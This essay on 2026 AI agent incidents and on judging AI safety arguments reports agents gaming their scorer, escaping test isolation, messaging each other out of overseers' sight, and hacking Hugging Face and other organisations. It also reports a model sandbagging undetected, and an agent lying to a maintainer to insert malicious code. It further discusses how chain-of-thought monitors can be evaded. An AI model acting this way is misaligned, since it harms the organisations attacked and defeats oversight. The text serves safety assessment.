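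OpenAI partly acknowledges this in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it writes that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It had used the July incident to guide both its new training and its new test. Doing well on that test shows that OpenAI addressed a known problem, but it is weaker evidence about problems nobody has seen yet. Failures may also be getting harder to notice. According to the card, Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests without getting caught, it succeeded.

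A developer may also update a model several times a year, and strictly speaking each update restarts the count of clean trials. Results from a closely related model are still some evidence, but nobody has a tested rule for how much. Applying them to a more capable model is especially risky, because it may have options that its predecessor lacked. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's system cards, argues that "no big disaster yet" only modestly offsets a risk that rises with capability. As an invented example, if the chance of a disaster is 1% for one generation of models and doubles with each new generation, the first five generations would pass without a disaster 72% of the time, and the sixth would carry a 32% risk.

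Tests can also be weak evidence because of how they are graded. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the AI systems evaluating that model came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Using several graders adds little if they all miss the same kind of failure.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack to training runs that began in May. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They overloaded a shared server in early July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests. The agents set up another message board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face over the following days. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

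METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most of these agents were trying to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI later explained that this was unnecessary, because the agents had already worked out the correct answers by cheating and the scorer would have accepted those answers.

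The investigation was independent but limited. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they examined and could redact what they published. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they describe such agents as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the public has mainly the company's own account of both.

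Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes smaller breaches with a different cause. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the tests. Three models broke into three organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The oldest model, Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped once it realised this. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

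AISI found the third set. It had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see how capable the models were. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

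| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Main attack 11–13 July; related activity from May to 19 July | April onwards | 25–28 July |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 in the attack | Six of 141,006 runs | Ten of 122 runs |
| How the agents reached the internet | They got around the controls | Somebody left it open by mistake | AISI allowed it |
| Known effects outside the test | Access to Hugging Face's systems and limited private data | Break-ins at three organisations; malicious software ran on 15 systems | A few limited effects, with no evidence of harm |
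| Who investigated | OpenAI with outside advisers; METR and Redwood on the agents' behaviour | Anthropic and Irregular, with METR in talks about a review | AISI, which plans a review with METR |

Meta also disclosed in August that a model had reached the internet through a testing error and exploited a weakness at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed six more cases on one day in September, and NDTV reports that the companies didn't learn of most of the breaches until months after they happened.

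A small test can establish little about differences between models. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%). Five other models had 44 runs between them and no recorded violations, but by the rule of three their combined rate could be as high as about 7%, more than twice the rate observed for Sol. Even that limit is too low, because the rule assumes independent runs, and some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

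### Rehearsal for a takeover, or a badly run test?

In Rob Wiblin's summary of his guest Christiano's view, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. In July, hundreds of agents cheated together for a high score, which Christiano says training teaches them to do. On this view, better containment treats the symptoms, and more capable agents with the same habits could eventually escalate in both of the ways these agents didn't.

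Newport blames a particular kind of agent. He says developers gave it hacking tools, removed the restrictions on its underlying language model, applied few checks to its actions, and left it running for days unsupervised. Millions of programmers use other agents every day without anything similar happening. He proposes that companies stop building this kind, and thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing so. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view, telling Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

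Each reading explains some evidence that the other explains poorly. Newport can explain the hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's normal conditions, and why 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. His account is weaker on the behaviour OpenAI found in training. For example, an agent with the ordinary job of recreating a software package broke into the testing system and copied the original. OpenAI says that such attempts increased during a training run that contributed to the July model, and that the training reinforced them. Some agents in AISI's test also broke the rules even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

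The agents' treatment of people is hard to reconcile with Christiano's reading. The Redwood investigator's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), notes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Some of them saw what the others were doing and declined to join in. An agent that attacks a company to improve a test score is dangerous, but its goal is far more limited than power over governments. The AISI case comes closer to the first missing escalation, because that agent treated a person as an obstacle and lied to get past him. But AISI can't yet tell how far the agent thought the situation was fictional.

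The two readings are partly compatible, because a badly configured test explains why the agents had the opportunity and training may explain why they took it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, emphasises training. He told Scientific American that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to avoid such behaviour and still can't prevent it. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people are lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents got out, Anthropic's and Meta's had access by accident, and AISI's had it by design. He thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

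### Observations that would separate them

The interpretations predict different results when a tester changes only the conditions or only the model.

| Observation | If the set-up was mainly to blame | If it was an early loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The same agents get ordinary tools, solvable tasks and normal safeguards | Unauthorised actions almost disappear | They become rarer but persist, especially when the model doesn't suspect a test |
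| More capable models do the same tasks under the same conditions | The rate stays roughly level | The rate or the severity rises |
| Agents learn that somebody is about to stop them | They stop, or take no notice | Some hide, mislead people or obstruct the shutdown |
| Developers retrain a model against the known failures | It also behaves well in unfamiliar situations | It avoids the known failures and finds others |

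Filling in the last row requires tests that the developer didn't use in designing the training, preferably run by outsiders. Astra's results don't fill it in yet. OpenAI built its test around the July incident, so the 0% result is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations, and Newport could dismiss AISI's simulated attacks as more of the hacking he already warns about. A better test would give Astra an ordinary office task in which it could gain by going beyond its instructions.

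A hundredfold drop doesn't decide the first row either. If, hypothetically, 20% of agents misbehave in the bare set-up, 0.2% would still misbehave under normal safeguards, or 40 agents out of 20,000. Whether those 40 act alone or find one another matters a great deal, because the July agents did things together that none could have done alone. An experiment would therefore have to run many agents at once.

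METR's proposals for investigating such incidents would also help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether the behaviour came from specific training runs, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned repairs would address the cause. Investigators can check the first in training records. Newport's explanation would be much weaker if the behaviour grew steadily over training on ordinary tasks, and Christiano's would be much weaker if it appeared only when the tasks were impossible and the restrictions were off.

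### How far an incident should move an estimate

An assessor can use these readings to decide how strongly an incident counts as evidence. For example, before July 2026 an assessor might have given a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that current training methods will produce agents that seriously resist human control once they are capable enough. (All figures in this example are invented.) To update, the assessor multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio.

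Someone who leans towards Christiano might say that an attack like July's had a 60% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25%. Someone who leans towards Newport might agree about the 60% but think that running hacking agents unsupervised had a 50% chance of ending this way even if the hypothesis is false. The ratio is 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 9 and the probability rises only to about 12%. Both accept every fact in METR's report, but they differ over how surprising the attack would be in a world where AI remains controllable.

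An assessor who describes the evidence vaguely can easily pick a convenient ratio. "An AI system hacked a company" was quite likely under either hypothesis. "Hundreds of agents knowingly went beyond their task and organised themselves to fool their scorer" was less likely under both, and arguably much less likely if AI remains controllable, so it gives a higher ratio. The assessor should also include the details that point the other way, such as the agents that refused and the rarity of attempts to deceive people.

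The starting figure also has to predate the incident. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in September, and Christiano gave his in November. Both knew about the July attack and had presumably allowed for it, so multiplying either man's odds by 3 would count it twice.

Accusers are especially likely to overcount evidence when they list several incidents. The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases share causes. Mythos 5 was involved in both Anthropic's case and AISI's, GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in both OpenAI's and AISI's, and all three tests lacked some of the usual protections. If each case had a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 27 only if the cases were independent. Once the assessor knows about the first case, the others are less surprising under either hypothesis and should get smaller ratios, perhaps 1.3 and 1.1.

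| How the assessor counts | Combined ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's case alone | 3 | 25% |
| All three cases, allowing for shared causes | 4.3 | 32% |
| All three cases as if independent | 27 | 75% |
| AISI's ten runs as if independent, each with a ratio of 3 | 59,049 | Over 99.9% |

The last row is absurd, but it follows from a natural way of talking about the evidence. AISI warns that its 19 actions "were not separate incidents", since most came from one sustained effort by one agent. The July attack can be counted as one attack, about 700 agents, or more than 17,000 recorded events that Hugging Face reconstructed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An accuser who wants a frightening figure will report the number of events where a company will report one attack.

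The burst of announcements in late July and August also doesn't mean that agents suddenly became more dangerous then. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had published its findings, and some of the breaches Anthropic found dated from April.

Hobbhahn is still right that similar behaviour at several developers matters. It makes a quirk of one company's training a less likely explanation, which is why the later ratios in the example are above 1. A company that blames each new case on a separate configuration error makes the opposite mistake to the accuser's, because the more errors it has to cite, the more likely it is that the cases have a common cause.

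Reassuring evidence needs the same discount. Suppose a set of safety tests has a 95% chance of coming out clean if the hypothesis is false, and an 80% chance if it is true, because the model may recognise the tests. A clean result then lowers a 10% estimate of the hypothesis's probability to about 8.6%. Ten similar clean results from the same developer would lower it to about 2% if they were independent, but a model that recognised the first set of tests would probably recognise the rest.

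### The danger and the company's conduct are separate questions

An incident is evidence about the danger mainly through what the agents did and why. The company's conduct should be judged separately, by what its staff had noticed beforehand, how quickly they acted, what they told others and what they fixed, because how frightening an incident is doesn't show how well the company handled it.

OpenAI's record in July was poor by its own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments and failed to act on them. One team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance. The company had monitors that checked its models'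 written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It says the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These failures would be careless even if Newport is right about everything, but they don't make it more likely that AI will escape human control.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee investigating the attack, makes a stronger accusation. In a letter quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), he claims that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. This matters for a charge of recklessness because anyone who approved the restart knowing what the agents were doing would have consciously taken a risk. If the knowledge stayed with one team, as OpenAI maintains, the failure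 looks more like negligence by an organisation with no good way of passing warnings upwards. Hawley also writes that leaders approved the restart "without understanding what the agents were doing", which fits negligence better than it fits his main accusation. Internal messages from late May to 8 July should settle which account is right.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, detected suspicious activity only on the 19th, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on the 21st. Anthropic took months to notice its earliest breaches, and began searching only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to. It then found all three incidents within two days and told the people it could reach within the week. AISI declared an incident and stopped its tests within an hour of the alert, but the alert came only because the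 agent had set off a general security alarm. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

Prompt disclosure and thorough repair are evidence of a company's good conduct. They provide little evidence about the size of the danger, since a developer can fix the flaw that one set of agents used without knowing what the next set will do. Critics can also err by treating a disclosure as proof that the company is worse than its competitors. Anthropic found six bad runs because it searched 141,006. A developer that has searched 1,000 comparable runs and found none can't rule out that its own rate is 70 times as high as Anthropic's.

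## Judging a safety argument when no trial is possible

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could study what had gone wrong, retrain its models and try again. Nobody could do that after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. When an activity risks either outcome, the developer has to argue that it is safe before starting it, and outsiders have to judge that argument without waiting for the result. Physicists have faced this problem at least twice.

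### The bomb that might have ignited the air

In the summer of 1942 a group of physicists met in Berkeley to plan an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to fuse as well, the fire would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible, and the project continued. The Los Alamos laboratory exploded the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test.

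The fullest version of the calculation is LA-602, a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 1946, more than a year after the test. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. A fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, about 1.6 to 1, at around 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb gets. They thought another cooling effect would prevent a fire even there. But they also wrote that "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and the complexity of the argument made further work highly desirable.

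The best-known number from this episode, three in a million, may have been the highest risk Arthur Compton would accept, though people often quote it as the odds the physicists calculated. Compton had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, and the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in 1959. According to Buck, he had decided to stop if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. In a world of 2.3 billion people, a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 deaths on average. LA-602 contains no such probability, and Bethe later insisted that probabilities didn't come into it because ignition was impossible.

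Bethe was right that the air would not ignite, but Los Alamos got another calculation badly wrong. In March 1954 its designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the underlying physics but had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium that supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites the test as a case of careful scientists failing even though they knew the stakes were high. The yield was two to four times the prediction, and an error that large would wipe out a safety margin of 1.6, though not the far larger margin at the temperatures Trinity could reach.

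### The colliders and the cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened on Long Island in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up near Geneva in 2008, smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions would create a small black hole. Others feared a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert every atomic nucleus it touched into more of itself until it consumed the planet.

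Physicists answered with an argument from cosmic rays. These fast particles, many with more energy than a collider can produce, have hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and the Moon has survived. But the argument had a gap. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might pass straight through, while one made in a collider's head-on collision could be slow enough to stay. In 1999 Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz tried to close the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often strangelets can form. They put the chance of disaster below two in a billion per year of RHIC's operation.

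Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out in 2004 that this was less reassuring than it sounded. Over ten years the limit comes to two in 100 million, and multiplying by six billion people gives up to 120 deaths on average. The most conservative limit in a separate report for Brookhaven, RHIC's home laboratory, gives up to 60,000 deaths. These limits were the highest risks consistent with the astronomical data, and nobody claimed that the real risk was this high. Kent was criticising physicists who had treated the limits as sufficient reassurance by themselves. He calculated that the risk would have to be below about one in a million billion per year, a limit two million times stricter, to be consistent with ordinary policy on radiation hazards.

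Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another weakness in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. After correcting for this, they still got an upper limit of one in a trillion per year on the risk of catastrophe, so the flaw in the argument did not mean that the collider had been dangerous.

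The LHC's main safety review, which CERN, the laboratory that runs it, published in 2008, didn't answer Kent with a smaller number. Its authors estimated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC research programmes on the Earth. They also used RHIC's own measurements to argue that the LHC was even less likely to make strangelets. On black holes they relied on a study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which Ord and colleagues praise for backing up each argument with another:

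1. Several physical theories imply that small black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived.
3. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either need longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

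A committee of scientists from outside CERN endorsed the review. It answered doubts about the evidence well, but it left Kent's other question open, because the reviewers never said how small a risk would be acceptable or who should decide.

### What AI developers lack

Both cases relied mostly on well-tested physics. Konopinski and his co-authors could be wrong about nitrogen by a large factor and their conclusion about the atmosphere would still hold, because they knew which quantities mattered and could assume the worst about each. AI developers have no equivalent equation for how a much more capable model will behave. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus to build on and notes that most AI risk standards predate frontier systems.

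AI also lacks a natural experiment. Cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions than the collider would for billions of years, which was evidence that the collider was safe. We have no comparable record of civilisations that built superintelligence and survived. The nearest substitute is experience with weaker models, but a stronger one may behave differently and may detect that it is being tested.

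Outside review is the strength AI developers could most easily acquire, and they already have some. The safety arguments for the colliders had the most, because the physicists published their calculations in full and a hostile reader could check every step, as Kent did. The safety argument for Trinity had almost none, because the project was secret and Teller, who had raised the alarm, helped write the report that dismissed it.

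### The chance that the argument is wrong

Although CERN's reviewers avoided giving a probability, Mangano once gave one in a talk. He put the risk of a black hole disaster below 1 in 10^40, a 1 followed by 40 zeros. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that an estimate like this lacks robustness, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is so much greater than the chance it describes. Ord and colleagues turn the objection into a formula:

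P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report can provide only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. To work out the actual risk, the reader also needs the probability that the argument is unsound and the probability of catastrophe in that case.

Suppose a developer claims that its next training run carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. An assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 10% if it is. (All three numbers are invented.) The total is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%, more than twenty times the developer's figure. Some 96% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so refining the developer's own estimate hardly helps:

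| What changes | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1% |
| The developer lowers its own figure tenfold, to 0.01% | 2.0% |
| Reviewers cut the chance of a flaw from 20% to 10% | 1.1% |
| The developer adds a second argument, independent of the first and equally reliable | 0.5% |
| The second argument is flawed half the time when the first one is | 1.1% |

The last two rows assume that the risk stays at 0.1% as long as either argument is sound. They show why Giddings and Mangano's structure was so effective, and how much of that benefit is lost if one mistake could invalidate both arguments.

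Nobody can measure the chance that a safety argument is flawed, but there are ways to do better than guessing. Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model of the particular situation is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. At Castle Bravo, the model was inadequate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. If each of the roughly 30 steps in the RHIC calculation had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the calculation was supposed to rule out.

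The risk if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is harder to estimate and easier to abuse. An accuser who assumes 50% without saying so is assuming most of the conclusion. An engineer who finds a mistake in a proof that a bridge will stand returns to whatever she would have thought without the proof, which is not necessarily that the bridge will fall. For the colliders, that estimate was low, as Tegmark and Bostrom's correction illustrates. For a frontier AI system, it is roughly the assessor's estimate from surveys, forecasts and incidents, which could be well under 1% or in the tens of per cent.

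The formula also lowers very high risk estimates from accusers. Suppose someone argues that a training run has a 99% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the assessor again allows a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total risk falls to about 81%.

### How a safety case works

A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe so that others can look for flaws. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument about whether a system is safe enough to deploy, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should also explain why the system is safe enough to develop. The broader definition suits AI better, because the Hugging Face attack came from a model OpenAI hadn't released.

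Suppose a developer wants to train a new model for two months in a data centre with no internet connection.

1. *The claim.* During these two months the model will not act outside the data centre. The claim has to name the system, the activity and the harm, or nobody can tell what would refute it.
2. *The argument.* The model can't get out and, if it tries, monitors will alert someone in time to stop it. The developer presents these as two independent defences.
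3. *The evidence.* Professional hackers and earlier models spent a month failing to break out. Staff also planted 300 imitation escape attempts in the records, and the monitors caught them all.
4. *Attempts to defeat it.* Critics can dispute the claim directly, for instance by finding a gap in the network. They can question the evidence by pointing out that staff wrote the 300 attempts, and that a more capable model might try something the staff hadn't thought of. Or they can accept the evidence and deny that the conclusion follows, because the alert takes an hour to reach anyone and an escape takes ten minutes.

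The developer must then repair the argument, make a weaker claim or call off the run. It should also record the objections it couldn't answer, since these are the basis for estimating the chance that the argument is flawed.

A safety case that doesn't seriously attempt the last step can do more harm than having none. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so they treated the work as paperwork and looked for reasons to confirm that belief.

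### What the developers publish

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a public safety case from a frontier developer. METR's review of one of them shows how a conclusion can be right when the argument for it is poor. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. In a hypothetical survey where all 15 respondents said no, the share of similar people who would say yes could still be as high as 18%.

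METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which is a calculation error in Ord and colleagues' terms. The bigger problem was in Anthropic's model of the danger, which covered AI fully automating AI research but left out the possibility that AI could speed the research up substantially before then.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had relied on the report alone. Other evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6, led it to agree that the risk was very low. A critic who leaves out that agreement makes Anthropic look worse than METR thinks it is, but the agreement quoted by itself, as a defender might quote it, hides that the company had not proved its case.

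OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases after an agent escaped from training in September. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model's actions. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express lists some of the proposed safeguards in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, use versions of the new model to attack their own containment, monitor the agents live, and keep tamper-proof records of what the agents did.

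These are sensible precautions, and several respond directly to what went wrong in July. But a list of safeguards becomes a safety case only when somebody argues that they are enough for a particular model and run. OpenAI says it has since started using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes several layers of protection that back one another up and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. The reader should ask what could defeat several layers at once. A model that is good at finding gaps in its containment might also be good at hiding its plans from a monitor. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure that the September plan would be enough, but thinks it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried out all of it.

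### Four questions for the reader

Readers should check which activities, models and dates a safety case covers. OpenAI's September guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express notes that they leave out internal and external use of the finished model. A company could therefore follow them throughout training and still give a dangerous model to its own staff. A safety case can also cover too much. METR (2025) reports that Anthropic's pilot report, which put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at very low but not negligible, applied the same assessment to future models within certain limits. It is important to check what would take a new model outside those limits. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic discovered only after that date that its models had broken into three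 organisations.

*Who checked the argument, and what could they see and publish?* When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had real access, but Anthropic decides each time whether to grant it. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report and hadn't done so.

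On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the arrangement, but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

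*How much depends on the model's own reasoning or ratings?* A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useful only while the model writes down what it is actually doing. Apollo will test the claim that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to protect this evidence by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that decide on rewards, since a model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that earns a higher reward. Ratings have a similar weakness when a developer uses one of its models to judge another. A good test is to set aside all evidence that relies on a model's honesty or judgement and see whether the rest still supports the claim.

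*What finding would stop the work, and who could stop it?* A case that names no such finding reads like a decision already made. OpenAI's proposal is fairly strong here. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers would review each case, that any one of them could veto the run, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody confirmed an urgent alert in time. All the managers work for OpenAI, though, so a veto would cost their employer money. OpenAI has stopped a release over bad results. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But stopping a release is easier than stopping training, and OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base.

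### Whether any safety case could satisfy a determined critic

A developer could object that this method is rigged. No argument is certain to be sound, so a critic can always claim that the chance of a flaw is too high, and if the harm is human extinction, even a tiny chance looks unacceptable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of this objection called Pascal's mugging, in which a small probability of a large enough disaster would rule out almost anything. It replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

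Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. For trivial cases like this, Ord and colleagues argue that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. AI is different because the accusers can describe a mechanism, and some of the developers' own researchers accept it.

Neither reply deals with a critic who would reject any evidence. The fairest way to identify such a critic is to ask her, before she reads the safety argument, what result would change her mind. Kent passed this test because he named a limit that physicists could try to meet. METR passed it in practice by accepting that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. A critic who demands proof that nothing can go wrong is setting a standard that no aircraft or vaccine has met.

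A critic might also answer that no result available today would persuade her about a superintelligent system, because nobody knows how to produce the right kind of evidence. This is a reasonable position, and OpenAI's leaders come close to sharing it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. They proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer that accepts this rule can't hold the lack of a convincing safety case against the critic, because the rule makes it a reason not to build the system yet.

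## Comparing the developers' conduct with a standard of care

A developer that can't prove its next model safe still chooses how carefully to train, test and release it. Courts have barely begun to work out what standard of care applies to frontier developers. Until they do, an assessor can look at the limits other dangerous industries work to, the duties in AI laws, the ratings outside experts publish and the conduct of competitors. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions, since a company might obey every AI law while running a risk that no regulator would accept from a chemical plant.

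### How much risk other industries may impose

The US Federal Aviation Administration advises that each kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner should have an average chance of no more than about one in a billion per flying hour. Engineers derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flying hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The engineers took that rate as the limit for the whole aircraft, assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the limit equally among them.

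The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a much looser benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to the core. The benchmark can be looser because core damage does not necessarily kill anyone. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the building around it contained nearly all the radioactive material. An AI developer that wants to compare itself with a reactor therefore has to show that it has a second barrier that would hold even if the model tried to escape.

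In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most risk that an industry may normally impose on any one member of the public. A company under that limit must still keep reducing the risk until any further step would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Extinction would kill everyone, so the yearly risk of extinction is also each person's yearly risk of dying that way. At about 1.05% a year, a 10% risk over ten years is 105 times the HSE's limit. But other estimates from the same surveys and forecasting panels give very different results:

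| Estimate, spread evenly over its period | Each person's yearly risk of death | Compared with the HSE's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 1 in 95 | 105 times as high |
| Tournament experts: 3% chance of extinction by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 3.9 times as high |
| Tournament superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | About half |
| 2026 expert panel, slow progress: 0.08% chance by 2030 of losing a tenth of humanity | 1 in 56,000 | Less than a fifth |

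The claim that AI companies exceed the legal limit for a factory a hundredfold therefore depends on the 10% estimate, which is a personal judgement. HSE inspectors, by contrast, can usually start from records of how often valves and storage tanks fail. The limit also applies to one company's activity, whereas the estimates cover everyone's AI. If we assume that one developer accounts for a tenth of the risk, the figure in the first row falls to about ten times the limit.

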